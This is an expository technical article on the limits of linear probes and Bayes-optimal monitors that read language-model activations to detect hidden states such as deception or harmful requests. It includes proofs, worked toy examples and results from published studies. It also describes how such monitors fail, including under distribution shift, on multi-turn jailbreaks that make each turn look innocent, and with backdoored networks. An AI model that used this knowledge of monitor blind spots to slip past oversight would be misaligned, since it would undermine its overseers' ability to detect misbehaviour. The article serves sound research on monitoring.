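# Linear probes and Bayes-optimal monitors: the limits of detecting hidden states in neural networks

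## What a probe is, and what the best possible monitor is

A probe is a small classifier that uses a neural network's internal numbers to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a user is asking for help with a crime. Safety researchers fit probes to language models, the networks behind chatbots, hoping to detect things the visible text doesn't reveal, such as deception. Probability theory limits how well any such detector can do, and a probe can fall short of that limit for several reasons. So when a probe fails, the network's numbers may contain no information about the property, or the probe may have missed information that is there.

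### Activations and probes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual architecture, the transformer, keeps one long list of numbers for each token and revises it layer by layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the list after a layer as the sum of the list before it, the output of an attention module (which brings in information from other tokens), and the output of a small feed-forward network (which works on each token separately). The list at one layer and one token position is an activation, or hidden state.

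A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant: score = w·h + b. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so its boundary in the space of activations is flat. A small-network probe computes the score using one or a few nonlinear layers, or an attention layer that learns which tokens to weigh most, which lets its boundary curve.

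To train a probe, a researcher runs the frozen network on, say, 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and records the activation at a chosen layer and token for each. Logistic regression then turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)), and adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log p over the harmful examples and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones. This loss penalises confident mistakes most. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that this problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Probes that are themselves small neural networks have no such guarantee.

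A method that takes less compute is to set w to the average harmful activation minus the average harmless activation. This needs no optimisation, but it ignores how the activations are spread around their averages, which logistic regression can take into account.

### From thermometer to alarm

Probes began as a diagnostic tool. Alain and Bengio compared theirs to thermometers that measure a network at many places without disturbing it. In one experiment, they fitted a separate linear classifier at the input of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and after each of its 16 blocks. The probes' error rate on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, apart from one tiny increase along the way.

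Each block computes its numbers from those of the block before, so it cannot hold more information about the image than that block did (this is the data-processing inequality). The probes improved anyway, because the network rearranged the information until a flat boundary could separate the classes. A probe's score therefore depends on both whether the information is there and what form it takes. Low probe accuracy doesn't show that a network fails to encode a property, and Barez and colleagues include that inference in their table of inappropriate uses of probing.

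Safety researchers turned the probe from a measuring tool into a monitor, which from here on means any rule that decides, from what it observes, whether to raise an alarm. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) is a typical example. Its detectors look for jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. They read only the activation at the last token of the prompt, at a middle layer, before the model has written any reply. A miss and a false alarm are different mistakes with different consequences. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the mathematics of trading one off against the other took shape around wartime radar and has hardly changed since the 1950s.

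### The best possible monitor

A monitor's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the score threshold for an alarm raises both. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve (AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half (Gao 2026, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. Two monitors with the same AUC can still have different TPRs at the FPR that matters. In an example from the textbook, one catches 80% of harmful cases at an FPR of 10%, while the other catches only 50%.

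Now for the ceiling. Write P₁(x) for the probability of observing x when the property is present, and P₀(x) for the probability when it is absent. The likelihood ratio is L(x) = P₁(x)/P₀(x). Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. For any given x, an alarm has some expected cost and silence has another, and the choice at one x does not constrain the choice at any other. The cheapest rule overall therefore takes the cheaper option at each x separately. With a little algebra this becomes a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

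alarm when L(x) ≥ (share of harmless cases × cost of a false alarm) / (share of harmful cases × cost of a miss).

This rule is the Bayes-optimal monitor, and its error rate is the Bayes error. A probe whose score is any increasing function of L(x) can make exactly the same decisions, even if its probabilities are very inaccurate, because only the order of the scores matters.

Often nobody can put a price on a miss, and the operator fixes a tolerable false-positive rate instead. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best monitor is still a threshold on the likelihood ratio. To see why, let R be the rule that alarms when P₁(x) > ηP₀(x), with η chosen so that R uses up the whole false-positive budget, and let Q be any other rule within the budget. Wherever P₁(x) − ηP₀(x) is positive, R always alarms, so Q cannot alarm more often. Wherever it is negative, R never alarms, so Q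 cannot alarm less often. Multiply the difference between the two rules by P₁(x) − ηP₀(x), add up over all x, and the total cannot be negative:

[TPR(R) − TPR(Q)] − η[FPR(R) − FPR(Q)] ≥ 0.

Since R's false-positive rate is at least as high as Q's, its true-positive rate must be too. (When x takes only a few values, R may need to randomize at the threshold to hit the budget exactly.) So no probe's ROC curve can rise above the likelihood ratio's, which *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) calls a maximal ROC curve.

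One number sums up how far apart the two distributions are. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest value of P₁(A) − P₀(A) over all sets A of observations. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses it to bound balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate (1 − FPR):

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV.

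To prove the bound, let A be the set of observations on which a monitor alarms. Its balanced accuracy is ½[P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)] = ½ + ½[P₁(A) − P₀(A)]. By definition, P₁(A) − P₀(A) is at most TV, so balanced accuracy is at most ½ + ½TV. The monitor that alarms whenever L(x) > 1 reaches this bound, because its alarm set contains every x that increases P₁(A) − P₀(A) and no x that decreases it. A randomized monitor cannot do better, because its balanced accuracy is an average of the balanced accuracies of deterministic monitors. Xu notes that the inequality is classical. When harmful and harmless cases are equally common and both kinds of error count equally, it is equivalent to a Bayes error of ½ − ½TV.

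In the simplest continuous case, x is a single number that is normally distributed in each class, with the same standard deviation in both. The logarithm of L(x) is then linear in x, so a threshold on x is optimal. The best achievable performance depends only on s, the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. At s = 1, the best balanced accuracy is 69% and the best AUC is 0.76. At s = 2, they rise to 84% and 0.92.

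### An example with four values

Real activations are messier than two bell curves. Suppose a toy network has an activation that consists of one number, which takes only four values, with these probabilities:

| Activation | Harmless | Harmful | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |

If half of all cases are harmful and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the threshold on the likelihood ratio is 1 and the best monitor alarms on 1 and 4. It catches 70% of harmful cases and flags 20% of harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. The bound gives the same result: TV = (0.30 − 0.10) + (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.5, and ½ + ½ × 0.5 = 0.75. The remaining 25% is Bayes error, which no monitor that sees only this number can remove. Ranking cases by likelihood ratio gives an AUC of 0.79. An operator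 who tolerates only 10% false positives should alarm on 4 alone, which catches 40% of harmful cases.

If harm occurs in only one case in 100 and the costs stay equal, the threshold rises to 99. No activation reaches it, so the Bayes-optimal monitor never raises an alarm, yet its error rate is only 1%. If a miss instead costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 1.98 and the monitor again raises alarms on 1 and 4. A monitor is optimal only for particular costs and a particular mix of cases. This is one reason to compare probes by balanced accuracy or AUC, which don't depend on how common harm is.

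### Optimal for which observation?

It also assumes a particular x. LLaVA, one of the models in the jailbreak study, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a 1,000-token prompt produces roughly 131 million numbers. A monitor could observe a single activation, all 131 million numbers, or the whole text together with the network's weights. Each choice has its own P₀ and P₁, and therefore its own Bayes error.

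The three are ordered, though. Gao's argument is that a frozen network computes its activation A from the input O by a fixed function, A = f(O), so any rule for A can also be applied to O by computing f(O) first. The best monitor of O therefore does at least as well as the best monitor of A. Formally, I(Y; A | O) = 0, which means that once O is known, the activation adds no information about the label Y. By the same reasoning, the best monitor of all layers and tokens does at least as well as the best monitor of one vector, which can be useless even when the vector next to it allows perfect detection.

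Gao adds the condition that O must contain everything that went into the activation. A text monitor that sees the conversation but not a hidden system prompt may well miss information that is in the activations. The weights can also matter. A rule designed for one known network can take that network's weights into account in advance, but an auditor who does not know whether a text came from a network with a planted backdoor or from one without may learn something from the weights that the text does not show.

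This also resolves an apparent conflict with *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). That paper compares the best monitor of a model's prompt and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) with the best monitor that also sees its activations. The second monitor can do better, by an amount that depends on how much the activations reveal about the label beyond the prompt and the written reasoning. But the paper models the activations as a separate channel that the text need not determine. When the text and a known set of weights do determine the activations, they add no information, and the two monitors perform equally well.

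Why probe activations at all, then, if the text is at least as good? Because the best text monitor is a mathematical object that nobody has in hand, and running it might mean redoing most of the network's work. Alain and Bengio make the point with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of the image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph helps someone who has to run. (The theory of usable information makes this precise, by counting only what a stated class of predictors can extract.)

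### Four ways to lose accuracy

Xu's bound can be split up further. Take a limited class of monitors, such as all linear probes on one activation, and let TV_H be the largest P₁(A) − P₀(A) over the alarm sets A that this class can produce. The best balanced accuracy within the class is ½ + ½TV_H, and the distance of any one of its members from perfection is a sum of three parts, none of them negative:

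1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − ½TV) + ½(TV − TV_H) + (½ + ½TV_H − balanced accuracy).

Xu calls the parts irreducible, knowledge and utilisation. For a probe, the irreducible part is the Bayes error. The knowledge part is the form gap, the accuracy lost because the probe cannot express the best rule. The utilisation part is mostly the estimation gap, the accuracy lost from fitting the probe on a finite number of examples. In a small-network probe, it also includes any failure of the optimiser. All three parts apply to data like the training data. If the inputs change in deployment, there is a further loss, equal to the probe's accuracy on the old data minus its accuracy on the new data. This loss can be negative if the new cases are easier.

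The toy network can suffer all four:

| Rule | Balanced accuracy | Loss at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best monitor (alarm on 1 and 4) | 75% | 25 points, Bayes error |
| Best linear probe (alarm on 4) | 65% | 10 points, form gap |
| Linear probe fitted on 20 examples (alarm on 3 and 4) | 60% | 5 points, estimation gap |
| The same probe on changed inputs | 50% | 10 points, changed distribution |

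Once a probe reaches the Bayes error, more examples or a bigger probe won't improve its score. Only a different observation, such as another layer or token, can change this limit.

A more flexible probe reduces a form gap, but more training examples do not. In the toy network, harmful cases cluster at both ends of the scale, and a linear probe on a single number can only flag cases on one side of a threshold. The probe's AUC is 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the likelihood ratio, and it performs about as poorly on its training data as on new data.

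An estimation gap shows up as a difference between those two scores. Suppose the 20 training examples are ten harmful cases, with counts of 2, 1, 4 and 3 for the four values, and ten harmless ones, with counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1. Such a sample is not unusual. Raising an alarm on 3 and 4 is right for 70% of these examples, better than any other cut, so the researcher keeps that rule. Its true balanced accuracy is 60%. With more examples, the researcher would eventually return to the better cut.

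A changed distribution is worse, because the probe first passes a fair test on held-out data. Suppose a new group of users arrives and harmless requests shift from value 2 to value 3, so that their probabilities become 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.10. The probe now flags 60% of harmless cases and 60% of harmful ones. This is a null result, meaning a score indistinguishable from chance, but the best monitor using the same number still scores 75%.

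The jailbreak study had a similar result for attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation so that each turn looks innocent. With no such attacks in the training data, the detector's accuracy on them was 11.2%, since their activations lie close to those of harmless prompts. Adding five examples greatly improved accuracy, and the gains levelled off somewhere between 5 and 15 examples. The monitored model was the same throughout, so its activations already contained the information needed to detect these attacks before the detector was trained on any of them.

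## Proofs about shape: when a linear probe is the best possible detector

The four-value network had a form gap because its harmful cases sat at both ends of the scale. Some other arrangements have no gap, so a linear probe is as good as any detector that reads the same activation. Whether there is a gap depends on the shape of the two clouds of activations, one for each class. For some simple shapes, the best linear probe and the best possible monitor both have exact formulas.

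### Two clouds of the same shape

Suppose the activations in each class follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution in many dimensions. The distribution has a mean μ, the centre of the cloud, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together. Let the harmful mean μ₁ differ from the harmless mean μ₀, and let Σ be the same in both classes. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of each density is −½(h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ). Subtract the harmless version from the harmful one. The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in both and cancels, which leaves

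log L(h) = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m),

where Δ = μ₁ − μ₀ and m is the midpoint between the means. This is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, so it is a linear probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹Δ. Its score rises with the likelihood ratio, so the best linear probe is Bayes-optimal, and no neural network of any size can beat it on this activation.

Its AUC follows in two steps. For any weights w, the score of a random harmful case minus the score of a random harmless one is normal, with mean w·Δ and variance 2wᵀΣw. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

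AUC(w) = Φ(w·Δ / √(2wᵀΣw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that the AUC is highest when w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ. The maximum is Φ(s/√2), with s = √(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ). This s extends the separation from one number to many by measuring it along the best direction. The AUC is again 0.92 at s = 2, and it reaches 0.998 at s = 4.

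Hai and Li study probes for social bias, which are meant to recover a demographic attribute from a model's activations. On paraphrased sentences about men and women, they estimated s = 2.8 for the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The formula gives an AUC of 0.977, and the probe scored 0.984. For race in the same model, s was 5.7, which gives an AUC of almost exactly 1, and the probe scored 0.990. The agreement is good, but the formula is hard to test when s is above 4, because every prediction is then at least 0.997.

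### Why the difference of means needs whitening

The probe that sets w = Δ ignores Σ. It is optimal when the noise has the same size in every direction, because Σ⁻¹Δ then points the same way as Δ. Otherwise it can be much less accurate than the optimal probe. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. In both classes, each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Harm raises the average of the first number by 1 and doesn't change the average of the second.

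The difference of means uses only the first number, so s = 1 and the AUC is 0.76. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The second number alone has no information about harm, but it shares most of its noise with the first, so subtracting 0.9 times the second number cancels the shared noise. This reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19, which raises s to 2.3 and the AUC to 0.95.

Whitening is a change of coordinates that gives the noise the same variance in every direction. *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) defines a whitening matrix W by WWᵀ = Σ⁻¹. The matrices that satisfy this differ only by a rotation, which doesn't affect the probe. In the new coordinates, the activation is Wᵀh and the difference of means is WᵀΔ. Their inner product is hᵀWWᵀΔ = hᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, the optimal score, so the difference of means is the right probe after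 whitening.

Part of this holds without the Gaussian assumption. *Which Tasks Survive Self-Supervised Learning?* (2026) proves that if activations are centred and whitened, and the two classes are equally common and labelled +1 and −1, the linear probe with the lowest squared error has weights equal to half the difference between the class means. But without that assumption, this probe may not have the highest AUC of any linear probe, let alone be Bayes-optimal.

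Whitening is harder with a real model than with two numbers. Σ has a row and column for each of several thousand coordinates, and researchers usually estimate it from fewer examples than that, so the estimate has no inverse. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead uses (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives the plain difference of means, and a small one gives nearly full whitening. The paper scales λ by the average variance per coordinate, because that variance is about 0.01 in a Llama model but 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

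Logistic regression can learn the whitened direction without estimating Σ. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds this direction given infinite data and equal covariances. Hai and Li tested a similar case on synthetic data, with a nuisance factor that overlapped with the signal. Learned probes came within 0.005 of the best possible AUC, while the AUC of probes fixed to the signal's own direction dropped much faster as the overlap grew.

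Whitening also depends on the noise staying the same between training and deployment. If the correlation between the two numbers in the example disappears in deployment, the whitened probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.70, while the plain difference of means stays at 0.76. Marks and Tegmark whitened their probe only when the test data came from the same dataset as the training data, and used the plain difference otherwise.

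We also can't use the optimal weights to locate where the network stores the concept. In the example, harm changes only the first number, but the best probe gives the second a weight almost as large. Sadeghi and Becker compared the best direction for detecting a concept with the best direction for steering, which means adding a vector to the activation to change the model's behaviour. The best steering direction was closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

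### Same average, different shape

If the two covariances differ, the quadratic terms no longer cancel. The simplest case is a single number x that has mean 0 in both classes but a standard deviation of 1 in harmless cases and 3 in harmful ones. A linear probe can only rank cases by x or by −x. Both distributions are symmetric about 0, so a random harmful case ranks above a random harmless one exactly half the time, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

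Ranking by |x| does much better. The harmless case can be written as Z₀ and the harmful one as 3Z₁, where Z₀ and Z₁ are independent standard normal variables. The ranking is right when |Z₀| < 3|Z₁|. The point (Z₁, Z₀) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the AUC is the share of directions that satisfy this condition, (2/π)·arctan 3 ≈ 0.80. This is the best possible AUC, because log L(x) = (4/9)x² − log 3, which increases with |x|.

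A linear probe can match the best possible detector if the researcher gives it x² as well as x, because the log likelihood ratio is then linear in the probe's inputs. A small network can do the same with two ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The gap widens when many coordinates are like this. With ten independent ones, every linear probe still has an AUC of 0.5, while the sum of the squared coordinates has an AUC of 0.999.

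The second classic failure is the exclusive-or pattern. The activation has two numbers, x and y. Harmful cases form two equally common clusters centred at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), and harmless cases form two at (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. Any weighted sum of x and y is symmetric about 0 in both classes, so the AUC of every linear probe is again 0.5. The likelihood ratio is cosh(2x + 2y)/cosh(2x − 2y), which exceeds 1 exactly when x and y have the same sign. Classifying a case as harmful when the signs match is correct if the noise flips neither sign or both, which has probability Φ(2)² + (1 − Φ(2))² ≈ 95.6%.

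A linear probe can compute this rule if the product xy is added as an input. A network with four ReLU units can also compute it, because |x + y| − |x − y| is positive exactly when x and y have the same sign, and each absolute value takes two units.

A linear score with an AUC of 0.5 can still be useful at some thresholds. Suppose the operator in the unequal-spread example raises an alarm only when x > 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless cases. This catches 22% of harmful ones, compared with 39% for the best two-sided rule. The ROC curve starts above the diagonal and later crosses below it, and the two regions cancel to give an area of 0.5. The table gives the best balanced accuracy at any threshold.

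| Arrangement | AUC of a linear probe | Best linear rule | Best rule of any kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal spread, means 2 standard deviations apart | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| Equal means, standard deviations 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 62% | 74% |
| Ten independent numbers of that kind | 0.50 | 62% | 99% |
| Exclusive-or pattern | 0.50 | 70% | 95.6% |

Standard training won't find the 62% and 70% rules. When the class means coincide, logistic regression reaches its lowest loss with every weight at zero, so more data only brings the probe closer to a constant output.

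A quadratic probe on a full activation of 4,096 numbers needs a weight for each of about 8.4 million squares and products. Small networks and probes that first reduce the number of dimensions need fewer weights.

### Curved surfaces

Researchers often suspect that activations lie near a curved surface within the larger space. A linear probe would then measure the straight-line distance between two classes, although the distance along the surface may be much longer. Hai and Li work this out for a sphere of radius R, whose curvature is κ = 1/R². If two class centres are a distance r apart along the surface, the straight chord between them has length

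c = 2R sin(r/2R),

and this can never exceed the diameter, 2R. For classes that spread only a little along the sphere, the best linear AUC is approximately Φ(c/(√2·σ)), where σ is the standard deviation within each class along the chord. So the AUC cannot rise above about Φ(√2·R/σ), however far apart the classes are on the surface. With σ = 1, this ceiling is 0.92 for a radius of 1 and 0.76 for a radius of 0.5. On synthetic spheres with known curvature, the formula matched the measured AUC to within 0.013.

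This looks like another form gap, which a nonlinear probe should be able to close. In theory, a detector could reach an AUC based on r instead of c if it measured position along the surface and the noise affected only that position. Hai and Li tested this with two nonlinear probes. One, a kernel support vector machine, scores a new activation by its similarity to stored examples. The other, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), is a small neural network with one hidden layer. They also built an oracle that was given the true sphere, projected each activation onto it and compared distances along the surface.

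Neither probe beat the linear one in any setting where the predicted gap was larger than 0.02. The oracle matched the linear probe to within 0.002. In one setting with R = 0.5 and r = 1.5, which made the chord only 1.0 long, the two scored 0.934 and 0.933.

The reason is that the noise was ambient, meaning it moved activations equally in all directions, including off the sphere. In the extreme case, where each class is a single point on the sphere plus this noise, the two classes are Gaussians with equal covariance, centred at the ends of the chord. By the first proof, the linear probe is already Bayes-optimal, and neither distribution depends on the length of the arc between the points. Letting the classes spread slightly along the sphere changes this very little.

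Hai and Li write in their abstract that the kernel and MLP baselines confirm that the ceiling is specific to linear probes. Their experiment supports the opposite conclusion for ambient noise, as they acknowledge later in the paper. They didn't test noise that stays on the surface. They also make no numerical claim about curvature in language models, because their curvature estimator is too inaccurate there.

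Curvature produces a form gap when a class extends far around the surface. If harmful cases occupy two opposite arcs of a circle and harmless cases occupy the arcs between them, the classes again form the exclusive-or pattern.

### Circles in language models

Language models contain circular features. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) questions the common assumption that a model represents each concept along a single direction. The paper calls a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way. A circle is not reducible in either way, because knowing one coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

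To search for irreducible features, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. They grouped entries that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from each group alone and examined the resulting shapes. Days of the week and months each lay around a circle in calendar order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

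A linear probe fails on this circle only for certain questions. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so within the plane of the circle a linear probe can separate any run of neighbouring days from the rest. Along Monday's direction, Monday lies at 1 radius and its neighbours at 0.62, so a threshold between those values picks out Monday. Saturday and Sunday are even easier to separate from the working week. But no line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four days. Of the 126 ways to divide seven days between a positive and a negative class, a line can produce 42. A small network can produce all 126, for instance by running one linear probe for each day in the positive class and raising an alarm if any of them fires.

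A probe on the whole activation may not need that. Engels and colleagues point out that their circles are still linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. The activation has thousands of other dimensions, and if the averages for the seven days spread into six of them, a flat boundary can produce all 126 divisions. Its accuracy would depend on the noise in those dimensions.

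Engels and colleagues also suggested that the ring of days might be continuous, because phrases such as "early morning" moved the activation slightly towards the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Pushing the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore seems to have a direction separate from the ring, which makes it easier for a linear probe to find.

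Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is really seven separate states. As further evidence, a small change in the activation affects the later layers least near each of the seven days and more in between, though the authors caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model uses. They tested a single concept with only seven values. The result could be different for colour, which varies continuously.

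Their experiment on uncertainty comes closer to a failure of linear detection. They wrote prompts that left the day uncertain between two options, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". As the uncertainty grew, activations moved towards the centre of the ring instead of around it, and at an even split the average radius was 21–27% smaller. In this plane, a probe for uncertainty about the day, whichever day it is, would have to separate a large ring of certain cases from a smaller ring of uncertain ones around nearly the same centre. A linear score has almost no signal for this, but the squared radius x² + y² does, much as in the unequal-spread example. The rest of the activation may still reveal uncertainty linearly, for example through the word "sometimes".

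In ordinary web text, noise matters more than the days' circular arrangement. Activations for the same day lay a root-mean-square distance of 0.65 radii from their average, while the averages for neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter were Gaussian and equal in all directions, s would be about 2 for two neighbouring days and the best AUC in the plane would be about 0.92. Much of the scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shift by running each text with every day substituted in turn and subtracting the average. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, which would raise s to 5.5. A probe receives only one version of each text, so it can't subtract this average, but it may be able to estimate the shift from other coordinates and cancel it, as whitening does.

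### When only some cases carry the signal

A probe can also do badly even when the signal is perfectly linear. Benchmarks for social bias use sentences that all mention a demographic group, while most sentences in ordinary text mention none. Hai and Li model this as dilution. In each class, a fraction α of cases carry the signal and come from that class's Gaussian. The rest are neutral and come from a third Gaussian shared by both classes. All three Gaussians have covariance Σ, and the neutral mean is midway between the two class means.

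To find the AUC, draw one case from each class. Both carry the signal with probability α², and the linear probe then ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2). Exactly one carries it with probability 2α(1 − α). The means are then only s/2 apart, so the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)). Both are neutral with probability (1 − α)², and the ranking is a coin toss. Adding these up gives

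AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2.

At s = 4 and α = 0.3, the AUC is 0.72, down from 0.998 without dilution.

| Share of cases with the signal (α) | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 | Perfect separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.921 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.634 | 0.735 | 0.835 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | 0.581 | 0.647 | 0.722 | 0.755 |
| 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.595 |

No nonlinear probe can do better under these assumptions. Let v = ΔᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m), the score of the optimal linear probe. Dividing both class densities by the neutral density gives

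L(h) = [αe^(v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α] / [αe^(−v/2 − s²/8) + 1 − α].

As v increases, the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, so L increases. Ranking by the linear score is therefore the same as ranking by the likelihood ratio, and all of the probe's loss is Bayes error. The classes are no longer Gaussian, since each is a mixture of two clouds, but the linear probe is still optimal.

Hai and Li checked this on synthetic mixtures. When they used the true best direction, the measured AUC stayed within 0.006 of the formula's value across 35 combinations of s and α. In a separate test with 12 combinations, the kernel probe and the MLP never exceeded the limit. The linear probe exceeded it once, by 0.016, which is about what chance would produce with 2,000 test cases.

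Dilution and weak separation can lower AUC by similar amounts but have different practical consequences. The table gives an AUC of about 0.76 both for s = 1 without dilution and for perfect separation with α = 0.3. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first monitor catches 9% of positive cases. The second catches at least 30%, because every positive case that carries the signal scores above all the negative ones.

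A monitor for harmful requests may face a one-sided version of this problem, in which a fraction α of harmful cases stands out and the rest look exactly like harmless ones. By the same reasoning, no classifier can exceed an AUC of αΦ(s/√2) + (1 − α)/2, which is 0.65 at s = 4 and α = 0.3.

The claim about nonlinear probes depends on the midpoint assumption. Suppose the neutral cases lie beyond the positive ones on the same line, with all three groups perfectly separated. A linear probe then ranks neutral cases above positive ones. At α = 0.3 its AUC is 0.545, while a nonlinear rule that ranks the neutral cases between the other two groups gets 0.755.

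Hai and Li measured where the neutral cases lay for four attributes (gender, race, religion and age) in six language models. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the neutral average lay between the two class averages along the probe's direction. The exceptions were religion in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large. For GPT-2 Medium, their formula for an off-centre neutral group gives an AUC of about 0.60, but the trained linear probe scored 0.72. They say the off-centre group causes no problem because errors partly cancel, but that doesn't explain a difference this large. A likelier reason is that the three averages don't lie on one line. With so many dimensions, the probe's direction can then tilt until the neutral cases fall between the other two groups.

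Across all 24 combinations, probes trained on 300 sentences scored between 0.67 and 0.73 at α = 0.3, a little below the predicted maximum of about 0.755. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the estimated s was above 8 in every combination, so the prediction depended almost entirely on α. Hai and Li had also assigned the neutral sentences' labels at random, so nothing could predict them.

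Outside the experiment, neutral cases may still hint at a label. Hai and Li applied a gender probe trained only on sentences with explicit markers to sentences about occupations that mentioned no gender. It separated stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. If such hints correlate with the true labels, counting only the marked cases underestimates α, and the best possible monitor can do better than the formula predicts.

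## Proofs and tests about data: how many examples a probe and a null result need

The best linear weights are Σ⁻¹Δ, but nobody knows Σ or Δ for a real network, so researchers estimate them from labelled examples. A few hundred examples in several thousand dimensions can give an estimate that is mostly noise. The resulting probe can then do badly even though the best linear probe would be nearly perfect. Even when a probe works, a test with too few cases is too noisy to show it.

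### Noise in the estimated direction

In an easy case, both classes are Gaussian in d dimensions, every coordinate has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the class means are a distance s apart. A researcher who knows everything except the two means collects n examples, half from each class. The natural probe sets w to the difference between the sample means and puts the threshold halfway between them.

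Each sample mean averages n/2 examples, so its error has variance 2/n in every coordinate. Then w = Δ + e, where e is noise with variance 4/n per coordinate, the sum of the variances of the two errors. Over d coordinates, the squared length of e is about 4d/n. Since e points in a random direction, it is almost perpendicular to Δ. So w·Δ is about s², and the squared length of w is about s² + 4d/n.

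Now apply the probe to new activations. The average harmful score lies s²/2 above the threshold and the average harmless score lies s²/2 below it. Within each class, the standard deviation of the scores equals the length of w. The error rate is therefore

error ≈ Φ(−s² / (2√(s² + 4d/n))).

Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, prove that this is the exact limit when d and n grow in a fixed proportion. For d = 4,096 it gives these error rates:

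| Training examples | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 47.8% | 41.5% | 20.9% |
| 1,000 | 45.2% | 32.9% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | 37.9% | 20.0% | 2.8% |
| Unlimited | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |

The probe has the right form throughout, so any shortfall in the rows above the bottom one is estimation gap. The trained probe achieves a separation of s/√(1 + 4d/(ns²)), so it loses a larger fraction of s when the classes are weakly separated. Reaching 71% of s takes n = 4d/s² examples, which is 1,024 at s = 4 but 16,384 at s = 1. With 200 examples and s = 1, the probe's AUC is 0.53, compared with a best possible AUC of 0.76, and on most test sets it would be indistinguishable from chance.

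Accuracy on the training data does not reveal whether a probe will fail on new data. Each training example contributed to w, which pushes that example's score a further 2d/n towards the correct side. The training error is Φ(−½√(s² + 4d/n)), which is below one in a million for s = 4 and n = 200. Even at s = 0, where the labels are random, it is about three in a million.

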